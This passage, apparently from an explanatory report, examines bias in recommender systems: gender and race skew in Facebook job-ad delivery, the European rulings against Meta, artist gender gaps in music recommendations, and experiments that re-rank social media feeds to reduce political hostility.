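Language models can also give different groups of people different recommendations. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked a model to suggest products for people of a stated gender and race and found marked differences between groups. This test shows what the model associates with each group, but a shop's system would normally also have a purchase history to use. The associations matter most for new users, who have little or no history. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender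 Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested this situation with music, film and college recommendations and found no simple relationship between a model's size and its bias.

Leaving gender out of the request doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model can infer it from a name, a pronoun or writing style. Developers can instruct the model to ignore such characteristics, but *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that this sometimes makes a model overcorrect. For instance, a model that infers from a pronoun that a job seeker is a woman might therefore suggest engineering jobs, even though her experience is in accounting.

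## Unequal exposure in job advertising and among artists

People can't apply for jobs they never see advertised, and musicians earn little from streaming if listeners never come across them. Job ads are unusually easy to test because researchers can buy the ads themselves and hold everything constant except the platform's choice of viewers. Such tests on Facebook have found large differences by gender and race in who sees the ads. Some of these differences come from predictions about who will respond, and others from the higher price of reaching women.

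### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser supplies an ad, sets a budget and describes the audience that may see it. The platform then decides who in that audience actually sees the ad, a step known as ad delivery. Whenever a page has room for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads whose audience includes that user, usually bidding on the advertisers' behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to pick the winner:

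total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. So Meta ranks ads partly by predicted engagement, much as it ranks posts, and partly by how much the advertiser bids.

In an invented example, an employer bids $2 per click for a job ad with a quality score worth 1 cent, and asks the platform to show it to both men and women.

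| Cause of the gap | User | Predicted click rate | Job ad's total value | Best rival ad | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Man | 1.5% | 4.0 cents | 3.5 cents | Job ad |
| Prediction | Woman | 1.0% | 3.0 cents | 3.5 cents | Rival |
| Competition | Man | 1.5% | 4.0 cents | 3.5 cents | Job ad |
| Competition | Woman | 1.5% | 4.0 cents | 4.5 cents | Rival |

Either way, the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't. If the model underestimated the woman's interest, correcting the prediction would raise the ad's total value to 4 cents and she would see it. If the cause is a shop that pays more to reach women, correcting the model would change nothing, because it already predicted the same interest for the man and the woman.

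### Identical targeting and different audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure both causes. To study competition, they ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. This would happen if women cost more to reach, because a low-budget ad would lose more of the auctions for them.

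Researchers tested how an ad's content affects who sees it by changing the ad while keeping the budget, audience and timing the same. On average, more than 75% of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those shown a cosmetics ad were women. The ad's picture caused most of the difference, which was present from the start, before users had much chance to react.

Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures automatically. They tested this with pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but still contained the image data. When they targeted all American adults, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with about 44% for ads with stereotypically feminine pictures. The invisible pictures produced the same pattern as the visible ones. Users'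 reactions can't explain this, since users couldn't see the invisible pictures.

The researchers then advertised 11 types of job to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where people saw the ads. In the most extreme cases, viewers were 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Viewers were 51% Black for some housing ads and over 72% Black for others.

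The price of advertising to women can't by itself explain why lumber ads went to men and cashier ads to women. If it were the only cause, both ads would have skewed towards men by about the same amount. The difference might still be partly legitimate, because more men than women have worked in forestry and a platform could argue that it was looking for people with relevant experience.

### Equal qualifications and different workforces

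In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test of whether qualifications explain differences in how many women see a job ad. American employment law allows a preference for qualifications that a job requires, but not for a particular sex. The test pairs ads for jobs that have similar requirements but are at employers, or in industries, with different shares of women. Both ads in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women if the platform considers only qualifications, but different proportions if it has learned from the existing workforce or from past clicks.

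| Job | Fewer women in the existing workforce | More women in the existing workforce | Women among LinkedIn viewers in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 49% and 54% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 53% and 53% |
| Sales associate | Car dealer (18%) | Jeweller (62%) | 52% and 46% |

The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three different target audiences. On Facebook, the audiences that the two ads reached differed significantly in all nine tests. For instance, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad.

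On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests found no significant difference, and the ninth only just passed the threshold. With nine tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time. But the LinkedIn tests were small. The researchers again had to infer viewers' gender from their location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31–44% of the impressions in the test shown in the table. With the remaining impressions, the two driver ads had to differ by about 6.5 percentage points to show a significant result. The gap was 5.3 points, in the same direction as the workforces, while the sales ads differed in the opposite direction. So LinkedIn probably had no large, consistent skew, but it could have had a modest one.

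The researchers had asked the platform to show most of these ads to people likely to apply. They repeated the Facebook tests with ads set to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each type of job still found a significant gap. Asking for likely applicants therefore seems to increase the skew, but it isn't the only cause.

The paired design separates gender from qualifications but not from interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an ad from a jeweller, even if both are equally able to sell cars. In reply to the study, Facebook spokesperson Tom Channick told The Intercept (2021) that the system uses many signals to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that the company had taken steps against discrimination in ads.

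That may be a good reason to show someone a cosmetics ad, but it is a weaker reason to show them a job ad. A woman who would like to sell cars may miss a vacancy because other women ignored similar ads, and she has no way of knowing it existed. Imana and colleagues argue that engagement and revenue aren't job qualifications, so Facebook's ad delivery may break American law. They note that it is unclear whether this law applies to advertising platforms.

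Meta has since introduced a system to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit ads, but it may do little for job ads. In 2025 tests by Imana and colleagues, Black users made up 60–65% of the people who saw a hair-product ad without the system, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job ad. A legal settlement requires Meta to meet targets for housing ads, but Meta applies the system to job ads voluntarily. The comparison used a single ad and three audiences, so it shows a difference between the labels but not how the system affects real job ads.

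### When women's attention costs more

In 2015, researchers found that women were less likely than men to see ads for an executive coaching service, but they couldn't tell whether Google, the advertisers or users had caused this. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker looked for the cause of a similar gap. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and advertised it on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad, with the text "Information about STEM careers", targeted all men and women over 18.

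The job ad reached over 20% more men than women. Among people aged 18 to 24, men accounted for about 747,000 views and women for about 650,000, according to slides on the study from the Technology Policy Institute (2017).

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations for the gap. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest didn't seem to be the cause. A shortage of women on Facebook didn't explain the gap either. If the system had learned local prejudices, the gap might have varied with women's education, their participation in the workforce or general gender inequality in each country, but it was unrelated to all three.

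Ad prices fit the evidence better as an explanation. In separate data, women cost more to reach than men on average, and the difference was especially large in the age group where the gap between men's and women's exposure to the ad was widest. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that retailers pay more to reach women because women control much household spending. Data from an online shop supported this, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely to buy something than men who did.

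The evidence on clicks is weaker than it looks, because it covers only the women who saw the ad. If Facebook showed the ad only to the women most likely to respond, they would click more often than men even if women in general were no more interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also couldn't see rival bids or how the ad's quality score was calculated. The experiment by Ali and colleagues is stronger evidence that price matters, because it changed only the budget.

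Average click prices in the Facebook test can understate how much more advertisers offered to reach women, because they cover only the auctions that the ad won. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click cost around 12 cents for either sex, and women's clicks cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more. But the website at first bid at most 20 cents per click, so when rivals offered much more for a woman's attention, the ad lost and that higher price was not included in the average.

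Lambrecht and Tucker report that men also saw the ad more often on the three other platforms they tried. Press figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) support this for Google, where men viewed the ad about 38,000 times and women about 29,000 times. They don't support it for Twitter, where women viewed the ad 66,000 times and men 52,000 times, even though views by women cost about 17% more each (roughly $46 in total for women and $31 for men).

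Competition in ad auctions reduces women's exposure to job ads, because women are more expensive to reach than men. In hiring, by contrast, economists have sometimes hoped that competition would reduce discrimination, because employers can pay less to workers whom others reject. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that regulators wouldn't have discovered the problem from published code, because they would probably have seen only a program designed to minimise advertisers' costs.

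### Why the remedies differ

If a learned prediction causes the gap, the platform can change the model's training data or correct its predictions for job ads. If price causes the gap, either the employer has to spend more to reach women, or the platform has to show them the job ad and give up the shop's higher bid.

To even out exposure, an employer could run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but the platform refused the ads because American law forbids aiming a job ad at only one sex. In *Algorithm-Based Advertising* (2022), they note the irony that a law against discrimination rules out a fairly simple correction. Their original paper suggested that platforms could offer to distribute an ad equally across groups.

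In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) could test separate campaigns because their ads weren't for jobs. They worked with an American state agency that used Google Search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, in a campaign designed to maximize clicks, 55.0% of views came from users Google classified as male, counting only users whose gender it had inferred.

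The researchers then divided the money almost equally between ads for men and ads for women. The male share of views fell to 52.2%, still above half because women cost more to reach. To equalise views, the agency would have had to spend more on women than on men.

Price was probably not the only cause of the original gap. Men had also clicked on the ad more often than women, which may have led a campaign optimised for clicks to favour them. A second campaign was optimised to reach people who would go on to use the website's resources, which women were slightly more likely to do, and its male share was 48.6%. Corpus and Koenecke say that, from outside Google, they can't separate the causes.

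Single-gender campaigns also leave out everyone whose gender Google hasn't inferred. When the researchers included these people, reaching women became cheaper, but the male share of views in the click campaign was 54.7%, and the difference from the original 55.0% could be due to chance.

### The Dutch and French decisions

In 2025, two European equality bodies ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender. Much of the background came from Global Witness, a campaign group that had bought job ads and recorded who saw them. Its tests covered the Netherlands and five other countries, and CNN published the findings in 2023, according to Egypt Independent.

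On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. It held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this. The Institute ruled that showing vacancies to Dutch users in this way was "prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender", as translated in HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

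France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, followed with a ruling on Facebook's job ads on 10 October. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The evidence was that Facebook had shown ads for mechanics almost exclusively to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*.

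The Défenseur classed this as indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. A complainant doesn't have to prove intent, so the classification can apply to software even if nobody at Meta decided that mechanics should be men.

Like the results for the lumber and cashier ads, those for the mechanic and preschool teacher ads are evidence against price as the main explanation. But unlike Imana and colleagues' paired ads, this comparison doesn't account for qualifications, and more women than men are trained preschool teachers. Meta could therefore argue that part of the difference was justified, but that wouldn't explain why a trained male teacher should miss the ad.

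The Défenseur recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job ad delivery non-discriminatory (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta had three months to set out how it would do so (Kumararajah), but it rejected the ruling on 4 November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither body can impose a fine, so their findings matter mainly as pressure on Meta and support for later court cases.

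### Women in music recommendations

Streaming services pay musicians largely according to how often people play their songs, so recommendations affect their income too. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, interviewed nine artists, seven of them men, about how recommenders should treat musicians. The artists mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all favoured giving women more exposure. Some wanted services to do so gradually, because they thought a sudden change might drive listeners away.

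The researchers then measured women's exposure in listening records from Last.fm. Their larger dataset covered about 112,000 listeners and 33,000 solo artists. They trained a recommender based on matrix factorisation and compared it with two simple alternatives.

| | Past listening | Matrix factorisation | Most popular items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share, artists | 25.3% | 25.4% | 32.4% | 23.3% |
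| Women's share, tracks | 25.3% | 29.0% | 66.7% | 21.7% |
| Average place of first woman, artists | | 7.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Average place of first man, artists | | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Measured by share, matrix factorisation did not widen the gender gap in past listening, and it slightly narrowed the gap for tracks. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) had compared several recommenders that learn from similar users' choices. According to Ferraro and colleagues, it concluded that these recommenders pass on the gender bias in their data.

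On average, the first woman appeared in about eighth place and the first man before second place, which Ferraro and colleagues take as evidence of unequal exposure. But these averages don't show that the model ranked women lower than listeners would have. If women made up 25.4% of artists and were spread evenly across all lists, the first woman would appear in about fourth place on average and the first man at 1.3. Both came later, which suggests that some lists consist almost entirely of men while others begin with several women. A model that perfectly reflected the taste of a fan of male metal bands could produce a nearly all-male list. Comparing these ranks with those in each person's own most-played artists would show how much the model adds to the gap.

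A group's average share of recommendations can mislead. Two thirds of the recommendations from the list of popular tracks were by women, but they included only 130 different tracks by women, compared with 18,825 under matrix factorisation. Nearly all the attention went to a few stars, which doesn't help little-known singers.

The size of the gap also depends on the standard it is measured against. About 23% of the solo artists with a recorded gender in the original dataset were women, so their 25% share of listening was slightly higher than their share of artists, but half the 50% that some of the interviewed artists wanted. A recommender that matches current listening can still be unfair by those artists' standard, because prejudice may already have affected who gets a recording contract and what people choose to listen to.

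Ferraro and colleagues simulated a gradual correction that moved every male artist down a fixed number of places. Simulated listeners played all ten recommended artists, and the researchers retrained the model on those plays for 20 rounds. Moving men down by seven places raised women's share to almost 2 percentage points above their share of current listening and reduced a measure of accuracy by 4.9%. Moving men down by 20 places raised women's share by more than 6 points and reduced accuracy by 15%.

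Like other tests on past behaviour, the accuracy measure counts recommendations of unfamiliar artists as mistakes even if listeners would have enjoyed them. The simulated listeners also couldn't skip anything. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how simulated listeners choose artists and how the system orders them. The ordering affected women's exposure over time more than the listeners' behaviour did, so a service can considerably influence the gap even if its model didn't create it.

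## Ranking for something other than engagement

A company can reorder a feed by changing what goes into each post's score, even if its predictions of clicks and replies stay the same. Researchers did this on real platforms in several recent experiments, mostly to make political feeds less hostile. The new rankings slightly improved how people felt about their political opponents, but the effect on how much people used the platforms varied.

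### Four ways to change the score

The simplest way is to change the weights on existing actions. In the earlier example, counting replies for less was enough to put the holiday photo above the angry remark. But this treats all replies alike, whether they are grateful or furious. Three other methods add new terms to the score:

score = engagement score + a × P(worth seeing) − b × P(hostile) + c × lower approval rate

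P(worth seeing) is the chance, predicted from survey answers, that this user would call the post worth their time. P(hostile) comes from a classifier, a model that estimates from a post's content whether it has a certain property, so it is the same for every reader. The last term rewards bridging, which means approval from people who usually disagree. One way to measure it is to predict the share of each political side that would approve of the post, then use the lower share. The company sets a, b and c, which determine how much each term counts.

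Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of a feed. One attacks the opposing political party, and the other reports that two mayors from rival parties have agreed on flood defences.

| Term | Weight | Attack: value | Attack: points | Flood report: value | Flood report: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | | | 0.55 | | 0.40 |
| Worth seeing | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
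| Hostile | −0.2 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Lower approval rate | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| New score | | | 0.49 | | 0.81 |

The attack ranks first on engagement alone, and the flood report ranks first on the new score. Either the hostility term or the bridging term would have reversed the order by itself. The survey term would have done so only if the company raised its weight above 0.5.

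The bridging term uses the lower approval rate because a bonus for average approval could favour the attack over the flood report. If 90% of one party and 5% of the other approve of the attack, and 45% and 40% approve of the flood report, the attack averages 47.5% and the flood report 42.5%.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018, and its own staff soon warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place. Late in 2017, internal charts had shown people engaging less, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how the people involved were connected. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it in January 2018 as a way to favour personal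 connections over viral news and videos, according to leaked documents described by Gizmodo.

The team put together the first version of the point system in just over a month, and staff asked how they could use rigorous research to decide the value of a like or a comment that quickly. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN Business that the measure wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

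The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained about the results. Content that set people arguing about race was doing well, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for much of its audience, so Peretti had an interest in how Facebook ranked posts. But Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021) quotes the Journal as reporting that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because this brought in comments and reactions.

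Short experiments on readers miss this kind of adaptation by writers. The leaked documents don't include a controlled comparison, though, so they can't show how much of the anger came from the ranking. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change by pointing to the long history of partisan divisions.

Facebook later stopped rewarding angry reactions in its ranking. Starting in 2017, it had counted reaction emojis, including the angry face, five times as much as a like, Merril and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A predicted 10% chance that a user would react angrily to a post therefore raised the post's score as much as a predicted 50% chance of a like. Internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation,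 toxic language and low-quality news. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaks, reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of such posts, and Facebook eventually cut it to zero. Angry comments still counted as much as other comments.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Researchers can now target hostility directly by using language models to classify the text of posts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for a classifier. Most of the same team then tried this on X, in an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues,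 2024).

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser in July and August 2024. They installed an extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Before they changed the feeds, about one post in ten met this test.

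Two experiments ran side by side, each with its own control group. One pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The other added hostile posts that fitted the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The changes began after three days of ordinary use and lasted a week.

| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
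| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on emotions had faded by the survey the day after the experiment, but the effects on warmth had not. The warmth estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with an increase of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees in the first experiment and a decrease of 0.2 to 4.8 in the second. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

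The two experiments had effects of similar size even though the first changed the feeds far more. By a rough calculation, the first removed about ten hostile posts from every 100 and the second added between two and three. The added posts may have had more influence because they mostly attacked the other side, while the demoted ones came from both sides. The estimates are imprecise, so the similarity could also be a coincidence.

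The researchers describe the shift as equal to about three years of rising hostility between the American parties. However, the long-term rise has persisted, and nobody knows whether the effect of a week's reordering would. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American in *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that it might fade or build up.

The early version reported no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people liked and reposted. In the published version, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they still engaged with a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

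### Three feeds on Bluesky

Piccardi and colleagues could only rearrange posts that X had already selected, without knowing how it had selected them. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build complete feeds. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 active Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election.

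One ranking was chronological. Another ordered posts by predicted engagement, based on what the user and the wider community had engaged with before. The third, called "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking and then adjusted the political posts. In order of priority, it lowered posts by people who posted more than five times in 24 hours, lowered toxic posts, and raised constructive ones.

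After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also saw more moral outrage and more toxic political content, and they perceived more dislike between the two parties. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that none of the feeds significantly changed participants' posting, liking or sharing.

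The researchers first called the third feed "representative", and the journal's referees objected. The original design capped posts from a user's own political side at 75%, and one referee wrote that it was hard to call such a feed fully representative. Brady and colleagues replied in the published review file that a feed can represent either a platform's posts or its users, and that theirs was meant to represent the users. They also dropped the 75% cap.

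A feed that mirrors a community's posts can misrepresent its members. Suppose 90 people post once a day and ten people post 20 times a day. The ten write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%, although they are only 10% of the users. If those ten are also the angriest, the feed will make the whole community look angry.

But a second referee pointed out that the new design still didn't aim to match users' topics, their extremity or the balance between left and right, and asked for a different name, so the researchers renamed it. The criticism also applies to how Brady later described the feed. He told Kellogg Insight that the team made no top-down decisions about content and only evened out users' voices. Yet two of the feed's three rules concern how toxic or constructive a post is, whoever wrote it. The feed therefore unsurprisingly contained less toxic content. More surprisingly, it also contained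 less constructive content than the engagement feed, and the second referee asked the researchers to explain why.

Brady said the diversified feed didn't lose people through boredom, but the study required participants to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week. Their visits therefore can't show how much they would have used the feed by choice, though their answers can show which feed they liked better. The enjoyment finding also compares the diversified feed with the engagement feed, so it doesn't show that people preferred it to a chronological one.

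In an additional analysis, people with the chronological feed felt less animosity towards the other party than those with the engagement feed. Removing ranking had no such effect in the experiments on Facebook and X, but these results may not conflict. Bluesky gives new users a chronological feed by default, so the engagement feed probably switched ranking on for many participants. That would fit the result on X, where only switching ranking on had an effect, although not on feelings about the parties.

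### Five new rankings on three platforms

The largest test so far came from a competition in which researchers submitted designs for better rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three of the entries, added two rankings of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Their sample was 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. Each person saw either one of the new rankings on all three platforms or, in the control group, the platforms' ordinary rankings.

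| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
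| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |

The first two rankings only reordered the posts the platform had supplied, but they moved the average post about 15 places in a list of 50.

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures the increase in warmth towards opponents, while some of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

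The evidence for the fall in polarization is not very secure. It was only narrowly significant at the 5% level, and the researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, so at least one could easily have looked significant by chance. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which supports the finding. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence, but they slightly raised people's trust in others generally.

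It isn't clear which change mattered. Raising constructive posts had no significant effect by itself, but raising them while also lowering toxic ones did. The difference between the two rankings could be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that lowering toxic posts was the important part. Add News did about as well without targeting hostility.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on a standard set of questions about, for instance, whether they had recently learned something useful or had a meaningful connection with someone. Most of this fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts the person didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones people valued, and add that news can be depressing and having one's preconceptions contradicted can be unpleasant.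 One of the two rankings that reduced polarization therefore also made people's experience worse, while the other, which combined bridging with less toxicity, had no significant effect on experience.

The project also shows how much a classifier's quality matters. The team dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length, and dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts. On a live platform, errors like these would wrongly raise or lower some posts, and writers could exploit them, for example by padding their comments.

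### Approval from both sides in practice

Diverse Approval came closest to bridging in the strict sense, but it relied on estimated approval. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find it. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and the lower score decided its priority. The researchers did not systematically check these scores against real people's opinions, so the weak result may reflect poor estimates rather than a flaw in bridging.

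Some live services use real reactions. The best known is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate short notes that correct or add context to posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, also looks for statements that different groups support, and Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments, according to Stray and colleagues. None of these orders a whole feed by bridging. Notes and consultations also have an advantage over a feed because people come to them to give a judgement, while most people scrolling through a feed react to only a few posts.

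*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment outside the platforms that used real reactions to build whole feeds. Nearly 500 people first responded to short posts arguing about political and social topics, which showed how different groups received each post. Different algorithms, including engagement-based and bridging-based ranking, then compiled these posts into feeds, and around 1,000 other people reported their beliefs before and after seeing one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, the alternatives to engagement ranking can lead to more accurate and less polarized beliefs. But these participants saw a single feed of prepared arguments, with no jokes, holiday photos or posts from friends competing for their attention.

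### Who chooses the goal

Ranking by engagement is already a choice about what people see, but the choice is more obvious when a ranking is meant to change political attitudes. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that ranking for this purpose raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement.

Whoever writes a classifier's definition decides what to demote. Opposition to cooperation between the parties is one of the eight features in Piccardi and colleagues' definition, but some people hold it as a considered political position. A post needed four of the eight features to qualify, which gives such people some protection. But the language model assessed only what a post expressed, so a truthful post accusing politicians of undermining an election could qualify if it expressed enough anger.

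Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that, because of concerns about censorship, the team had been careful not to remove any posts. Anyone who keeps scrolling can still find them. For most readers, though, ranking posts lower differs little from removing them, since participants whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did.

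Bridging leaves more of the decision to users because the company doesn't have to define hostility, but it still has to decide which groups count. If it uses the two main American parties, approval from people who support neither doesn't affect the score. Bridging can also bury accurate information that one side dislikes. If 80% of one party and 10% of the other approve of a well-documented report on a corrupt senator, the report scores 10%, while a recipe that half of each party likes scores 50%. So a bridging term makes more sense as one part of a score than as the whole score.

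Ranking by survey answers lets each user define good content, rather than applying one definition to everyone. But in the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by what users said they wanted made feeds less hostile partly by showing people less from their political opponents. Following individual preferences may therefore reduce people's contact with other views.

Companies might also avoid all these goals because they expect to lose money. Jason Burton, who led the experiment with prepared arguments, suggests with his colleagues that political regulation may therefore be necessary. A law could require platforms to test or offer alternatives. But if it prescribed the goal itself, the government would be deciding which political posts people see first.

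### Whether people would use the platforms less

Evidence is mixed on whether ranking for something other than engagement reduces use. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, which directly reduces revenue. But hiding posts also leaves people with less to look at, so reordering them might lose the platforms less revenue.

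In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized time on the site, any change should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could become better for society without people using them less. On X, though, Diverse Approval reduced active time, while the other four rankings appeared to increase it.

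These changes may not be permanent. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Participants had used the new rankings for roughly three to four months by the final survey, so the researchers think their measurements are close to the lasting effect. The ten-day experiment on X was much too short to measure a lasting effect.

Even the longer experiment leaves out several things that would affect a platform's income. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. Their friends also kept the ordinary ranking, and writers had no reason to change what they posted. If a company changed the ranking for everyone, writers might produce more of what the new score ranks highly, which could make the feed more attractive or fill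 it with imitations.

Time on the site may also be a poor guide to whether people keep using it. Industry experts cited by Milli and colleagues believe that ranking by predicted survey answers can make users more likely to keep coming back. If so, a company could lose a few minutes per visit but gain visits over the following year. To find out, it would have to use the new ranking for a random group of users for at least a year and count how many still use the service.

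## Re-ranking for variety and fair exposure

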